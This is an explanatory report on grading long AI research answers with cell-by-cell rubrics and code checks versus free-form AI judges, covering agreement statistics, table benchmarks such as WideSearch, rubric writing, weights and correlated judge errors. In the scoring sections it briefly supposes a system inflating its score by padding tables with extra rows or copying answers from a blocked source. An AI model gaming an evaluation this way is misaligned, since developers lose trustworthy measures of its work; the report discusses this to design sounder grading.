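# Grading Long Research Answers Cell by Cell: Reliability, Auditability and Cost Compared with Free-Form AI Judges

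## What is graded, who grades it and how agreement is measured

AI systems now write long-form research answers, such as comparison tables, literature reviews and market reports. These answers have several parts and gather and analyse information to address an open question. Developers grade them to compare systems, to catch a new version that has got worse and to train the next one. Experts are too slow and expensive to read every answer, so other AI models usually do the grading. A developer can ask a model for one verdict on the whole answer, or split the answer into cells, the smallest parts that get their own grade. A program or a model then applies a written rule to each cell.

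A typical request in *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 203 test tasks from the Chinese company Tencent, comes from an applicant comparing the University of Oregon with the University of Central Florida. The applicant wants each university's 2024–2025 out-of-state tuition and the school grades and SAT scores of its admitted students, including the range that covers the middle half of SAT scores and the midpoint of that range. The figures should come from official university or federal data, with two college-guide websites as backups only, and the answer should flag conflicts and gaps. Answers to requests like this are long, averaging from about 6,500 to 23,700 characters across the 12 AI systems that Wang and colleagues tested in August 2026.

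Two good answers to the Oregon question will differ in wording, layout and choice of sources, so no single text is the right answer. A middling answer might give both tuition figures correctly but report a median where the applicant needs a midpoint and fail to mention a conflict between two sources. Marking that answer only as right or wrong would leave out most of what the applicant needs to know. The standard also depends on the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, points out that a market scan and a scientific report call for different kinds of thoroughness, that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the correct facts change as the sources change.

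Test designers have mostly avoided grading long answers by asking questions with short ones. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge. They note that free text is closer to real use but harder and more expensive to grade.

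### The graders

A human expert can grade the Oregon answer and can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw, but experts disagree, sometimes badly. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the mean of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96. On a German mock exam with 15 or 16 graders per script, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. A claim that an AI grader "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless we know whether it was compared with one person or a panel.

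A free-form judge is a language model that gives an overall score or preference without rules specific to the question. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical prompt as a baseline. The model receives a request and two candidate answers, is told to consider "as many factors as possible", and names the better answer. The prompt does not specify which factors count or how to weight them.

A criterion judge is also a language model, but it decides only whether an answer meets one written rule. One rule for the Oregon question requires the answer to calculate the SAT midpoint as the mean of the 25th and 75th percentiles, rather than use a reported median, and to state the calculation. The judge receives the question, the full answer and that rule, and returns true or false with a reason of at most 30 words. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues also warn the judge not to be lenient just because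 an answer is long or well structured. The task is not trivial, since the relevant sentence may be anywhere in a long report. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test of this skill from 2,458 pairs of an output and a rule, each with a human label. The research reports in the test average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments).

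A code check is a rule that a program applies, such as an exact match or a numeric tolerance, and it always returns the same verdict for the same answer. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of code checks. Their main weakness is that they fail valid answers in an unexpected format.

Rules and judges are better seen as two ends of a scale. A program could confirm that the midpoint in the Oregon row equals half the sum of the two percentiles, but a reader, in practice usually a model, has to judge whether the answer clearly states its calculation. Written rules leave the model less to decide but do not replace it. Nagl sorts grading methods by who grades and by what the answer is graded against: nothing, a reference answer, general criteria, task-specific criteria, or another answer. This gives eight families, from an unaided human reader to a model that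 compares answers in pairs, and real systems mix them. One prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics*, for instance, has the model compare two answers but requires a pass or fail for each on every rule. A single table can also need several graders. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) check the dates in a list of concerts by exact match and have a model grade the venues against a written criterion.

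### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

A rule is the condition one cell must meet to pass. A rubric is the full set of rules for a question, with their weights and the method for combining them into a score, but both Wang et al. and Peng et al. use "rubric" for a single rule. Rubrics come from educational testing, where examiners wanted to turn private impressions of quality into criteria that others could apply.

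Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, adapt three levels of detail from that field. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, such as a mark out of ten for the whole Oregon comparison. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, for example accuracy, sourcing and presentation, each on a five-point scale. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition, such as whether the table has one row per school, so the grader no longer has to judge degree. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic form more as a forerunner of rubric grading than as an instance of it, because it has no separate criteria.

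Rules described as atomic often contain more than one requirement. The midpoint rule has three, and an answer that meets only two of them fails the cell. Wang and colleagues, however, tell their rule writers to put one independently testable requirement in each item, and Peng and colleagues dropped rules that combined several independent conditions when they built their test. Studies disagree about how far to split rules. One reason for caution is that, as Nagl observes, yes-or-no verdicts increase agreement between graders partly by discarding information. Two readers who would have scored an explanation three and five out of five may both record a pass.

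### Reliability, validity and auditability

Reliability means that an answer gets the same grade when the same grader or a different one grades it again. Validity means that the grade tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. A highly reliable grader can still have low validity.

Wang and colleagues ran 11 judge configurations three times each on 402 rules for which experts had already settled the right verdict. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, with its reasoning mode off, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0% of the rules but matched the experts only 75.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning setting was about as repeatable, at 98.8%, and matched the experts 84.3% of the time. Repeated runs alone would not have shown which was the better judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a similar pattern across 21 judge models and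 541,000 judgments, where high repeatability often hid a severe bias towards answers in a particular position; a judge that always prefers the first answer, for example, is perfectly consistent.

Cell-by-cell grading is valid only if each verdict is correct under its rule and the rules together cover what matters. If a rubric for the Oregon question tested only table layout, every verdict could be correct without showing whether the tuition figures were accurate. Bean and colleagues call this broader property construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included evidence for it.

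Auditability means that an outsider can trace a grade and contest it. Under Nagl's definition, the standard, its application to each answer and the final decision must all be open to checking. In one record from Wang and colleagues, a research group had asked for papers on winter wheat, and the AI system's list included one with spring wheat in its title. The rule excluded spring wheat, so the judge failed the cell and identified the problem in its written reason. A reader can look up the title and confirm the verdict, or object that the rule was too strict. A free-form judge might have given the list six out of ten with a paragraph of explanation, but without a standard fixed in advance, the reader would have little to check that explanation against. Auditability does not make a grade correct. A bad rule produces bad verdicts even when they are well documented, and a quotation proves that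 a passage is in the answer without proving that it satisfies the rule.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cells on which two graders give the same verdict. It can look impressive when nearly every cell passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 cells and agree on 84. They must then both pass 82 cells, both fail 2 and disagree on the other 16.

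| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two graders who passed 90% of cells at random would both pass a given cell 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on 82% of cells without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

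Here that is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is so low because, as the table shows, each grader failed ten cells but they had only two of those in common.

The same arithmetic can give a higher kappa to graders who agree less often. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, two sets of verdicts on yes-or-no criteria for AI research questions matched only 78.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0.53 because passes and fails were closer to even. Peng and colleagues' two groups of human labellers agreed on 90.4% of rules with a kappa of 0.808, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. Correcting for chance also makes a large difference for AI judges, lowering agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points in all 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested.

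Kappa also has a weakness, because its value depends on how common failures are. A judge that catches 90% of bad cells and wrongly fails about 5% of good ones has a kappa against the truth of 0.85 on 1,000 cells if half are bad, but only about 0.25 if ten are bad. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good cells the judge passes and the share of bad cells it fails. False passes (wrong cells marked right) are measured as a share of bad cells, and false fails (right cells marked wrong) as a share of good cells, so the mix of good and bad cells does not affect the score. The judge above scores about 92% on both sets. A judge that passes everything would score 90% on plain accuracy if 90% of cells were good, but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

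The choice of agreement measure can change which judge a developer picks. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it preserves more of the true difference between two AI systems when a developer compares them. If a judge flags a share *s* of real violations and a share *f* of acceptable responses, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. A true gap of 10 points therefore shows up as about 6.1 with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B. The derivation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, which may not hold if one system's style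 suits the judge better.

Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. For research answers, the "truth" is usually a set of labels that humans first had to agree on. Wang and colleagues' experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 rules they labelled, with a mean kappa of 0.715, and resolved those disagreements by discussion. It seems sensible to report kappa between the human labellers, and balanced accuracy for the judge against the labels they settle on.

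Rank correlation measures how closely two gradings agree on the order of the same answers or systems. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Wang and colleagues compared their rubric scores with human rankings of seven AI systems. The top four were the same in both, but the human graders put the rubric's fifth-placed system seventh, which moved the other two up a place. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the squared differences in rank, is 0.89 here. Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of systems. Of the 21 possible pairs, 19 are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so tau is (19 − 2) / 21, or 0.81. With so few systems, small changes in rank have a large effect on both figures. Moving that one system from seventh to fifth in the human ranking would raise both to 1.

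A high correlation also doesn't show that the grades are right. Nagl points out that the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. This error doesn't affect a ranking, but it can change whether an answer reaches a pass mark.

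## How a cell-by-cell grader is built

A table is the easiest long answer to grade cell by cell, because its rows and columns already mark out the cells. Wong and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance built WideSearch from 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Each asks an AI system to find all items of some kind and fill in a table about them. One question asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, English name, country, city and venue. Its answer key has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells.

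### From a table to verdicts

A program first parses the answer. The answer scores zero, whatever facts it contains, if it is not a valid table in Markdown, a plain-text layout format, or if its columns do not correspond to those in the key. Wong and colleagues had planned to test commercial deep-research products but switched to commercial assistants in web-browsing mode because the products often returned a long report with several tables instead of one. In *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean benchmark with the same kind of task, the share of answers with a readable table ranged from 38.6% to 100% across 20 AI systems.

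Wong and colleagues use a language model to pair the answer's column headers with headers in the answer key that have the same meaning, so a column called "Venue" could match "Host Venue". A program then removes stray spaces and standardises special characters so that these differences do not cause failures later.

The grader next matches rows of the answer to rows of the key. For each question, Wong and colleagues choose one or more columns that identify a row uniquely. In the concert table this is the date, so the grader compares the answer's row for 4th February 2010 with the key's row for the same day. The program can only join rows whose values in these columns are identical strings, so a language model first rewrites variants in the key's wording. In a table of AI models, for example, it changes "claude-3-7-sonnet" to "Claude 3.7 sonnet". An unmatched row in the answer counts as extra,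 and an unmatched row in the key counts as missing. If the language model fails to recognise a name, the answer therefore loses credit for every cell in that row.

Once the rows are paired, the grader scores each cell by the rule for its column. There are five types of rule:

- An exact match passes only the same string as in the key.
- A numeric rule allows small differences in value or format.
- A date rule accepts equivalent formats, such as "July 4th, 2024" and "2024-07-04".
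- A URL rule standardises web links before comparing them.
- A criterion judge decides whether a value with variable wording, such as a translated name, meets a written criterion.

Wong and colleagues published the settings for the concert question:

| Column | Rule | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Date (key column) | Exact match | Code |
| Concert's English name | Exact match | Code |
| Host country | Exact match | Code |
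| Host city | Roughly the same meaning as the key, or the same place | Model |
| Host venue | Roughly the same meaning as the key, or the same place | Model |

The division makes sense because a tour or a country has few accepted English names and the question prescribes the date format. Venue names are harder to match exactly. The answer key places a February 2010 Sydney concert at Acer Arena, which has since changed its name with its sponsors. An exact match would fail an answer that used the current name, but a model can pass it if it matches both names to the same building.

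With these settings, code grades 1,599 of the 2,665 cells and the model grades the other 1,066, or 40%. The model also affects cells that code grades. Code checks the date column by exact match, but the model has already rewritten variant dates in the key's wording so that the rows can join, which leaves little for the exact match to check. EvalScope's *wide search*, the toolkit's documentation for running the benchmark, says that a rules-only version is deliberately unavailable because the judge also aligns headers and row names.

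A criterion can include its own conditions. In the settings EvalScope reproduces for a table about university applications, the URL rule checks homepages and an exact match checks subjects. The judge grades application fees, with an extra instruction that if the key lists several fees, the answer must include them all.

The judge, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades a whole column in one call to save time. It receives the criterion and numbered pairs of values, one from the key and one from the answer, and must discuss each pair before scoring it 0 or 1. In a column on how much text various AI models can process, it passed "1mtokens" against "1m" and failed "128ktokens" against "200k". Comparing two short strings is much easier than finding a point in a long report, which probably helps explain why the pipeline matched human graders about 98% of the time. Wong and colleagues had also tuned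 the questions for agreement. Before admitting a question, they had the pipeline and human experts grade the same response, and revised the question and its key if the two scores were less than 95% similar.

### From verdicts to scores

The simplest score would be the share of the key's cells that the answer gets right. A system could raise that score by listing every item it could think of, since extra rows would cost nothing. WideSearch therefore uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's cells that are right) with recall (the share of the key's cells that the answer gets right):

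F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If *C* cells are right, F1 equals 2*C* divided by the number of cells in the answer plus the number in the key. Item F1 applies this formula to cells. Row F1 applies it to rows, where a row is right only if all its cells are right. Table success is 1 if the whole table matches the key and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone asks for the three museums in an invented town, with the opening date, the number of visitors in 2025 and the main collection of each. With the name as the key column, that makes three items by four columns. The grader leaves this record:

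| Item | Column | Answer | Answer key | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Museum | Name | Harbour Museum | Harbour Museum | Exact match | Pass |
| | Opened | 4 May 1987 | 4 May 1987 | Same date | Pass |
| | Visitors | 118,000 | 120,000 | Within 5% | Pass |
| | Collection | Historic fishing vessels | Fishing boats | Same meaning (model) | Pass |
| Mill Museum | Name | Mill Museum | Mill Museum | Exact match | Pass |
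| | Opened | 12 June 1996 | 12 June 1994 | Same date | Fail |
| | Visitors | 54,000 | 45,000 | Within 5% | Fail |
| | Collection | Spinning and weaving machines | Textile machinery | Same meaning (model) | Pass |
| Toy Museum | All four | Full row | No such row | Row match | Four extra cells |
| Clock Museum | All four | No such row | Full row | Row match | Four missing cells |

The answer has one row fully right, one row with two of its four cells right and one row about the wrong museum. Six cells are right and each table has 12 cells, so item F1 is (2 × 6) / (12 + 12) = 0.50. One row is fully right and each table has three rows, so row F1 is (2 × 1) / (3 + 3) = 0.33. Table success is 0.

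The answer would have scored higher without the Toy Museum. With only eight cells, its item F1 would be 12 / 20 = 0.60 and its row F1 would be 2 / 5 = 0.40. Table success would still be 0, because a table with one error gets the same score as a table with nothing right.

The choice between the three scores greatly affects how well a system appears to perform. The best set-up that Wong and colleagues tested in 2025, a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3 model, averaged an item F1 of 57.3%, a row F1 of 37.8% and a table success rate of 5.1% over four attempts at each question. The table success rate rises to 9.5% if only one of the four attempts has to succeed.

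A free-form judge might give the museum table 7 out of 10 and call it clear and mostly accurate. A developer could not tell from that grade whether the system had found the wrong museum, misread a date or merely written dull descriptions. From the cell-by-cell record, the developer can see which museum is wrong and that the system appears to have swapped two digits in a visitor figure.

In *Beyond Isolated Dots*, Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025) graded tables both as a whole and cell by cell. They asked 12 AI models to build 447 tables from sets of long documents such as company reports and court judgments. A judge model rated each whole table from 0 to 100. For the cell-by-cell grade, cells were paired with those in an answer key, a model scored each pair from 0 to 1, and code turned the scores into an F1. The AI models averaged between 68.7 and 75.5 on the overall rating but only 36.7% to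 42.7% on cell F1.

The two grades measure different things, so the gap does not prove that the overall judge misread the tables. Only 30% of the overall rating depended on the accuracy of the content. The other 70% was for understanding the request, choosing suitable columns and following the format, and the prompt had already told the AI models which columns to use. A table with no accurate content could in principle have scored 70. Someone who saw only a rating of 75 could not have known that the table had earned less than half of the available credit for its facts.

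### Taking the model out of table grading

WideSearch needs a language model to pair headers and row names and to grade cells whose wording can vary. Two 2026 benchmarks use the same general design but compute their main scores without a judge.

Jeong uses a single comparator, a program that chooses its method by column type. It removes thousands separators and units from numbers and accepts anything within 5% of the answer key. It compares dates at the coarser of the two levels of detail, so a year alone matches a full date in that year. Web links must match on site and page, and the program compares names and free text using a standardised text match. Anyone with the data and code can reproduce the scores exactly.

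The same comparator helped build the answer keys. AI agents compiled the benchmark's 228 tables, and a separate pass looked up every value again and dropped columns where the two sources disagreed too often. With a naive comparison, this pass dropped sound columns because one source gave "12,742 km" and the other "12742". Using the same comparator for both tasks means that format differences ignored when building the key are also ignored when grading, but any fault in the comparator affects both.

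A uniform tolerance also suits some columns better than others. Five per cent is reasonable for a planet's diameter. But one of Jeong's questions asks for the age and vote share of every provincial leader elected in two Korean local elections, and both columns have a numeric tolerance. An answer of 63 would pass for a winner aged 60, and 49% would pass for a vote share of 51%.

Jeong tested for the opposite error, in which the comparator fails a correct value because of its wording. GPT-5.5 named all 12 cast members of a Korean dating show, but seven of the rows failed, mostly because it had written "3 children" where the key had "yes" or "Seoul" where the key had "Seoul, Korea". A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then reviewed the failed cells in columns for names, places and free text. Its corrections raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points in the nine AI systems for which Jeong gives figures. Stronger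 systems tended to gain more because more of their remaining errors came from wording, so strict matching had slightly narrowed the measured gap between strong and weak systems. The judge reviewed only failed cells, so the test could not find false passes such as those the 5% tolerance allows.

*SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) relies on people to settle differences in wording. Its 100 questions concern specialised public databases, for example on water quality or reptile species. For each question, trained reviewers write rules for converting an answer into a standard form, which a program then scores by a fixed calculation. The rules cover punctuation, date and unit formats, abbreviations and a few alternative names that the reviewers have checked against the source. A conversion may not fill in a missing value, correct a factual error or merge two things that are distinct in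 the source.

This approach can be more precise than a general comparator because each question has its own list of acceptable variants, which a critic can read. But it takes work for every question and helps only with variants the reviewers have thought of.

F1 ignores row order, so Li, Shen and colleagues add a separate score for questions that specify an order. This score is the share of pairs of matched rows that appear in the right order. If the key lists A, B, C and the answer lists A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in order, so the score is 0.67. An answer with fewer than two matched rows gets 0.

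The benchmark also shows how much a score can depend on the key column. On one water-quality question, GPT-5.5 found the right website but set the wrong filters and retrieved data for the wrong monitoring stations. None of its rows matched the key, so it scored zero on every measure. The zero is fair because the data did not answer the question asked. Across all 100 questions, the same system had an item F1 of 66.2% and a row F1 of 43.4%.

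"Item F1" does not always mean the same thing in these benchmarks, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing them. Wong and colleagues count cells, as do Li, Shen and colleagues. Jeong counts only row names, so the museum table, with two of its three museums right, would have an item F1 of 0.67 instead of 0.50. In Jeong's test, GPT-5.5 found nearly all the items, with an item F1 of 92.8%, but its row F1 was 53.7%, and 19.3% of its tables were entirely right.

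### Required points in a prose report

A prose report has no rows or columns, so someone has to decide what counts as a cell before grading it. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its cells from articles written by experts. The benchmark has 132 research tasks in 22 fields and 9,430 yes-or-no rules, an average of 71 per task. Each rule is a point the report must contain or a requirement it must meet, and covers recall of information, analysis or presentation.

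The researchers looked for open-access reviews from journals, conferences, and public or commercial institutions. They kept those whose conclusions came from gathering and analysing public information, and excluded any that relied on laboratory experiments or complex data mining. Each task is to answer a review's main question or part of it. If the subject changes over time, the task also includes the period to cover, so that a report is not marked down for using newer figures than the review's.

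Each rule must concern something essential to the task, test a single fact or inference, and state the expected content instead of just naming a topic. Numerical values need their own rules, with a margin of error only where the report has to calculate the value.

The condition about content affects the judge's job most. A rule that a report "gave reasons for labor loss" in small cities would pass any report that gave reasons, even invented ones. Li, Du and colleagues prefer a rule that states the reason, a mismatch in the structure of jobs, so the judge only has to find that statement in the report. They contrast this with a rule from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on whether an answer briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge without medical knowledge could not tell whether the causes were right. Research tasks often concern facts that no judge model can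 be expected to know, so a rule that doesn't include the answer mainly tests whether the report is complete and well organised.

Putting the content in the rule makes prose grading more like table grading, because each rule then contains part of the answer key. It also ties the grade to one article, so a report that argues for a different cause of labour loss, with good evidence, fails the rule. This seems acceptable when the rule checks a published statistic, but harder to defend when it checks analysis, where experts may reasonably disagree.

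Li, Du and colleagues write the rules in four stages. A language model first drafts the task and its rules from an article. The researchers then grade the article by the draft rules, since an article should pass rules taken from it. If the article passes fewer than 90% of either the recall rules or the analysis rules, the model probably invented some of them and has to start again. Next, human annotators remove redundant or illogical rules and clarify the wording. Finally, specialists in each field spend more than 400 hours in total reviewing and refining the tasks and rules.

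The later stages are necessary because the automatic test misses two kinds of problem. It does not catch rules about trivial details, since an article that happens to mention the detail will pass, and it cannot detect an important point for which the model wrote no rule. The specialists look for both problems. They also check that the analysis rules require reasoning, not just looking something up, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.

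*DeepResearch Bench II* (2025) grades reports with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which applies up to 50 rules per call, so an average task takes two calls. In the published code, the judge records a score, a reason and the supporting sentences from the report for each rule. The score is 1 if the report meets the rule with valid evidence, 0 if the point is absent, and −1 if the point is present but its evidence comes from a blocked source. Sources are blocked because the article behind a task is often freely available online, and a system that found it could copy the answers. The code counts blocked points separately, so a developer can distinguish a system that missed a fact from one that took it from a blocked source.

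Li, Du and colleagues also studied how well the judge agreed with human graders, because reviewing the rules does not show whether the judge applies them correctly.

Of the systems tested in late 2025, OpenAI's deep-research system based on o3 passed the most rules, 45.4%. It passed 89.2% of the rules on presentation, 49.9% of those on analysis and 40.0% of those on recall. The total is close to the recall figure because each rule counts equally and few concern presentation. A well-written report with thin content therefore scores badly, though a free-form judge might score it higher because of the writing. The top score has since risen to 56.1% on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 tasks and 9,287 rules.

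*ResearchRubrics* (2025) instead has people write and review all 2,593 of its criteria, arguing that reviewers who start from a model's draft may anchor on it. This is a reasonable worry about the four-stage method, although its reviewers can check the draft against an independent source, the expert article. Li, Du and colleagues object that the criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, about 26 per task, are too coarse and often depend on the judge's own knowledge.

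*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates rule-writing entirely. Its program builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a rule, which yields 44,102 rules for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task. The tree structure allows separate scores for breadth (how many main directions a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each chain of facts). The overall score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which penalises imbalance. A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth scores 40%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average.

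Rules can also come from what many experts do, instead of what one of them concluded. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the kinds of analysis that recur in expert reports on different subjects of the same type, and checks which of them a new report contains. This avoids tying the grade to a single article, but it measures completeness, not whether the arguments are valid. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes a model, trained on people's choices between pairs of reports, that writes rules for each question.

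A model must apply nearly all of these rules. Code can do more when a task produces something besides prose. According to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the APEX-Agents benchmark uses a program to check the state of the system's working environment at the end of a task, and a model to apply yes-or-no criteria.

### Weights and penalties

Li, Du and colleagues give every rule the same weight, but a rubric can also count some points more than others and deduct marks for faults. *ResearchRubrics* does both. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which uses it as a test, describes the calculation:

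score = (sum of the weights of all satisfied rules) / (sum of the positive weights)

A rule with a negative weight describes a fault, so "satisfying" it means committing the fault. Take the comparison of the universities of Oregon and Central Florida from the previous section, with four invented weights:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives both tuition figures correctly | +5 |
| Calculates the SAT midpoint from the two percentiles | +3 |
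| Flags a conflict between sources | +2 |
| Presents a figure from a college-guide website as official | −4 |

An answer that gives the right tuition but fails on the midpoint and the conflict scores 5/10, or 0.5. If it also presents a college-guide figure as official, it scores (5 − 4)/10, or 0.1.

The formula divides by the sum of the positive weights alone so that a perfect answer scores exactly 1. Dividing by the sum of all four weights, which is 6, would give a perfect answer 10/6, or about 1.67. Scores can still fall below 0. An answer that earned no points and committed the fault would score −0.4, so a developer who wants a scale from 0 to 1 has to decide how to handle negative totals.

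A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With these weights, correct tuition figures are worth as much as the midpoint and the flagged conflict together. An applicant who needs all three might prefer an all-or-nothing test, like table success in WideSearch. The weights are therefore judgments about what matters to the user, and calculating a score doesn't test whether those judgments are right.

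Overlapping rules unintentionally change the weights. If one rule required accurate tuition figures and another required accurate costs, one wrong tuition figure could lose marks twice. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, a specialist with more than 15 years in management consulting reviewed the draft criteria to make sure they did not overlap and together covered the quality of a consulting report.

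Verdicts can also give partial credit. *Dr.Credit* uses a version of ResearchQA, another test of research answers, in which a judge rates how fully an answer covers each point as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The score for a question is the average of these ratings. Zhong and colleagues give partial credit for lists inside table cells and multiply it by 0.8 if the list is incomplete or has extra entries. A list with three of four correct entries would then earn 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

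The last step combines the scores for separate tasks. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes the official total for DeepResearch Bench II as the average of the tasks' pass rates, so a task with 40 rules counts as much as one with 100. If a system passes 30 rules on each of two such tasks, its pass rates are 75% and 30%, which average 52.5%. Pooling the same verdicts would give 60 out of 140, or 42.9%.

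## What theory predicts about scores added up from many cells

When a grader adds many verdicts into one score, some of the judge's mistakes cancel out, but others remain, and an all-or-nothing score magnifies those. Simple arithmetic is enough to predict much of this without testing a particular judge.

### When errors average out

Suppose a judge grades an answer with 20 cells and has a 90% chance of being right on each. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, each verdict has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 around its expected value. If the errors are independent, the average of 20 verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √20, or 0.067. The judge gets two cells wrong on average, but the score is usually within about seven percentage points of its expected value.

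Independence is a strong assumption. Errors are positively correlated if a judge that is too lenient on one cell tends to be too lenient on the others. With *n* cells and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard deviation becomes:

0.3 × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

| Cells | Independent errors | Correlation 0.063 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.099 | 0.174 |
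| 100 | 0.030 | 0.081 | 0.166 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.164 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 20 verdicts are only as precise as three independent ones, and adding more cells barely helps.

Correlation within an answer matters less for a benchmark's average score. If errors in different answers are independent, averaging 200 such answers cuts the standard deviation due to judge error from 0.174 to 0.012. But a developer who treated the 4,000 cells as independent would calculate 0.005 and overstate the precision. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show the effect of this mistake when several judges vote on the same items. In one category of test data, a significance test that counted every vote separately found a difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each item once found one in only 52%. Developers who grade cell by cell can avoid the mistake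 by calculating uncertainty from answers, not cells.

### Why one judge repeats its mistakes

When one model grades every cell, it can get several verdicts wrong for the same reason, such as misunderstanding the question, accepting vague wording or overlooking a section of the report. Criteria also overlap in what they test. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) measured this overlap by changing answers so that they passed or failed one criterion at a time, and found some redundancy in 53% of the passing criteria and 29% of the failing criteria in an expert rubric. A judge that misreads a passage relevant to three criteria may well fail the answer on all three.

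Another cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found this effect in model judges, but whether it was stronger than in people depended on how the scores were calibrated. In one analysis, the judges showed a clearly stronger halo effect than the less affected human group. In another, no judge exceeded the more affected of the two human raters on either essay set. Grading each rule in a separate call should stop one verdict from directly influencing the next, but it doesn't correct the model's misconceptions.

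The correlation of 0.063 in the table comes from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu constructed short science answers so that the right verdicts were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, grade them against ten-point checklists. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72; it would have been 0.47 if errors had been independent. Differences in difficulty between checklist points explained about half of the excess, and the rest came from errors that occurred together in the same answers.

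Zhu's result suggests that 0.3 may be pessimistic for simple checks. But the answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which makes them easier to grade than a long report. Zhu's analysis also left out 30 of 210 answers because the judge's output was unreadable. A developer would have to measure the correlation on real research answers before relying on either figure.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because different models also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached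 about 94%.

However, panels whose judges make more independent errors aren't necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was still right on 93.3% of items. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones raised the panel to the equivalent of 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on only 91.5%. Both studies used short judgments, so their figures may not carry over to research rubrics.

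### All-or-nothing scores

One wrong verdict barely changes an average over many cells, but it can turn a whole-table success score from pass to fail. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 0.1% of good cells, and its errors are independent. A perfect table of 1,000 cells then passes with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the judge rejects it about 63% of the time. The same errors would lower the share of cells passed by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

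To accept 95% of perfect tables of this size, the judge could wrongly fail at most about one good cell in 20,000. A developer could instead pass any table with at most three failed cells, which would reduce wrongful rejections to about 2% but let through some tables with real errors. A person could avoid that compromise by rechecking the failed cells, which would average only one per perfect table.

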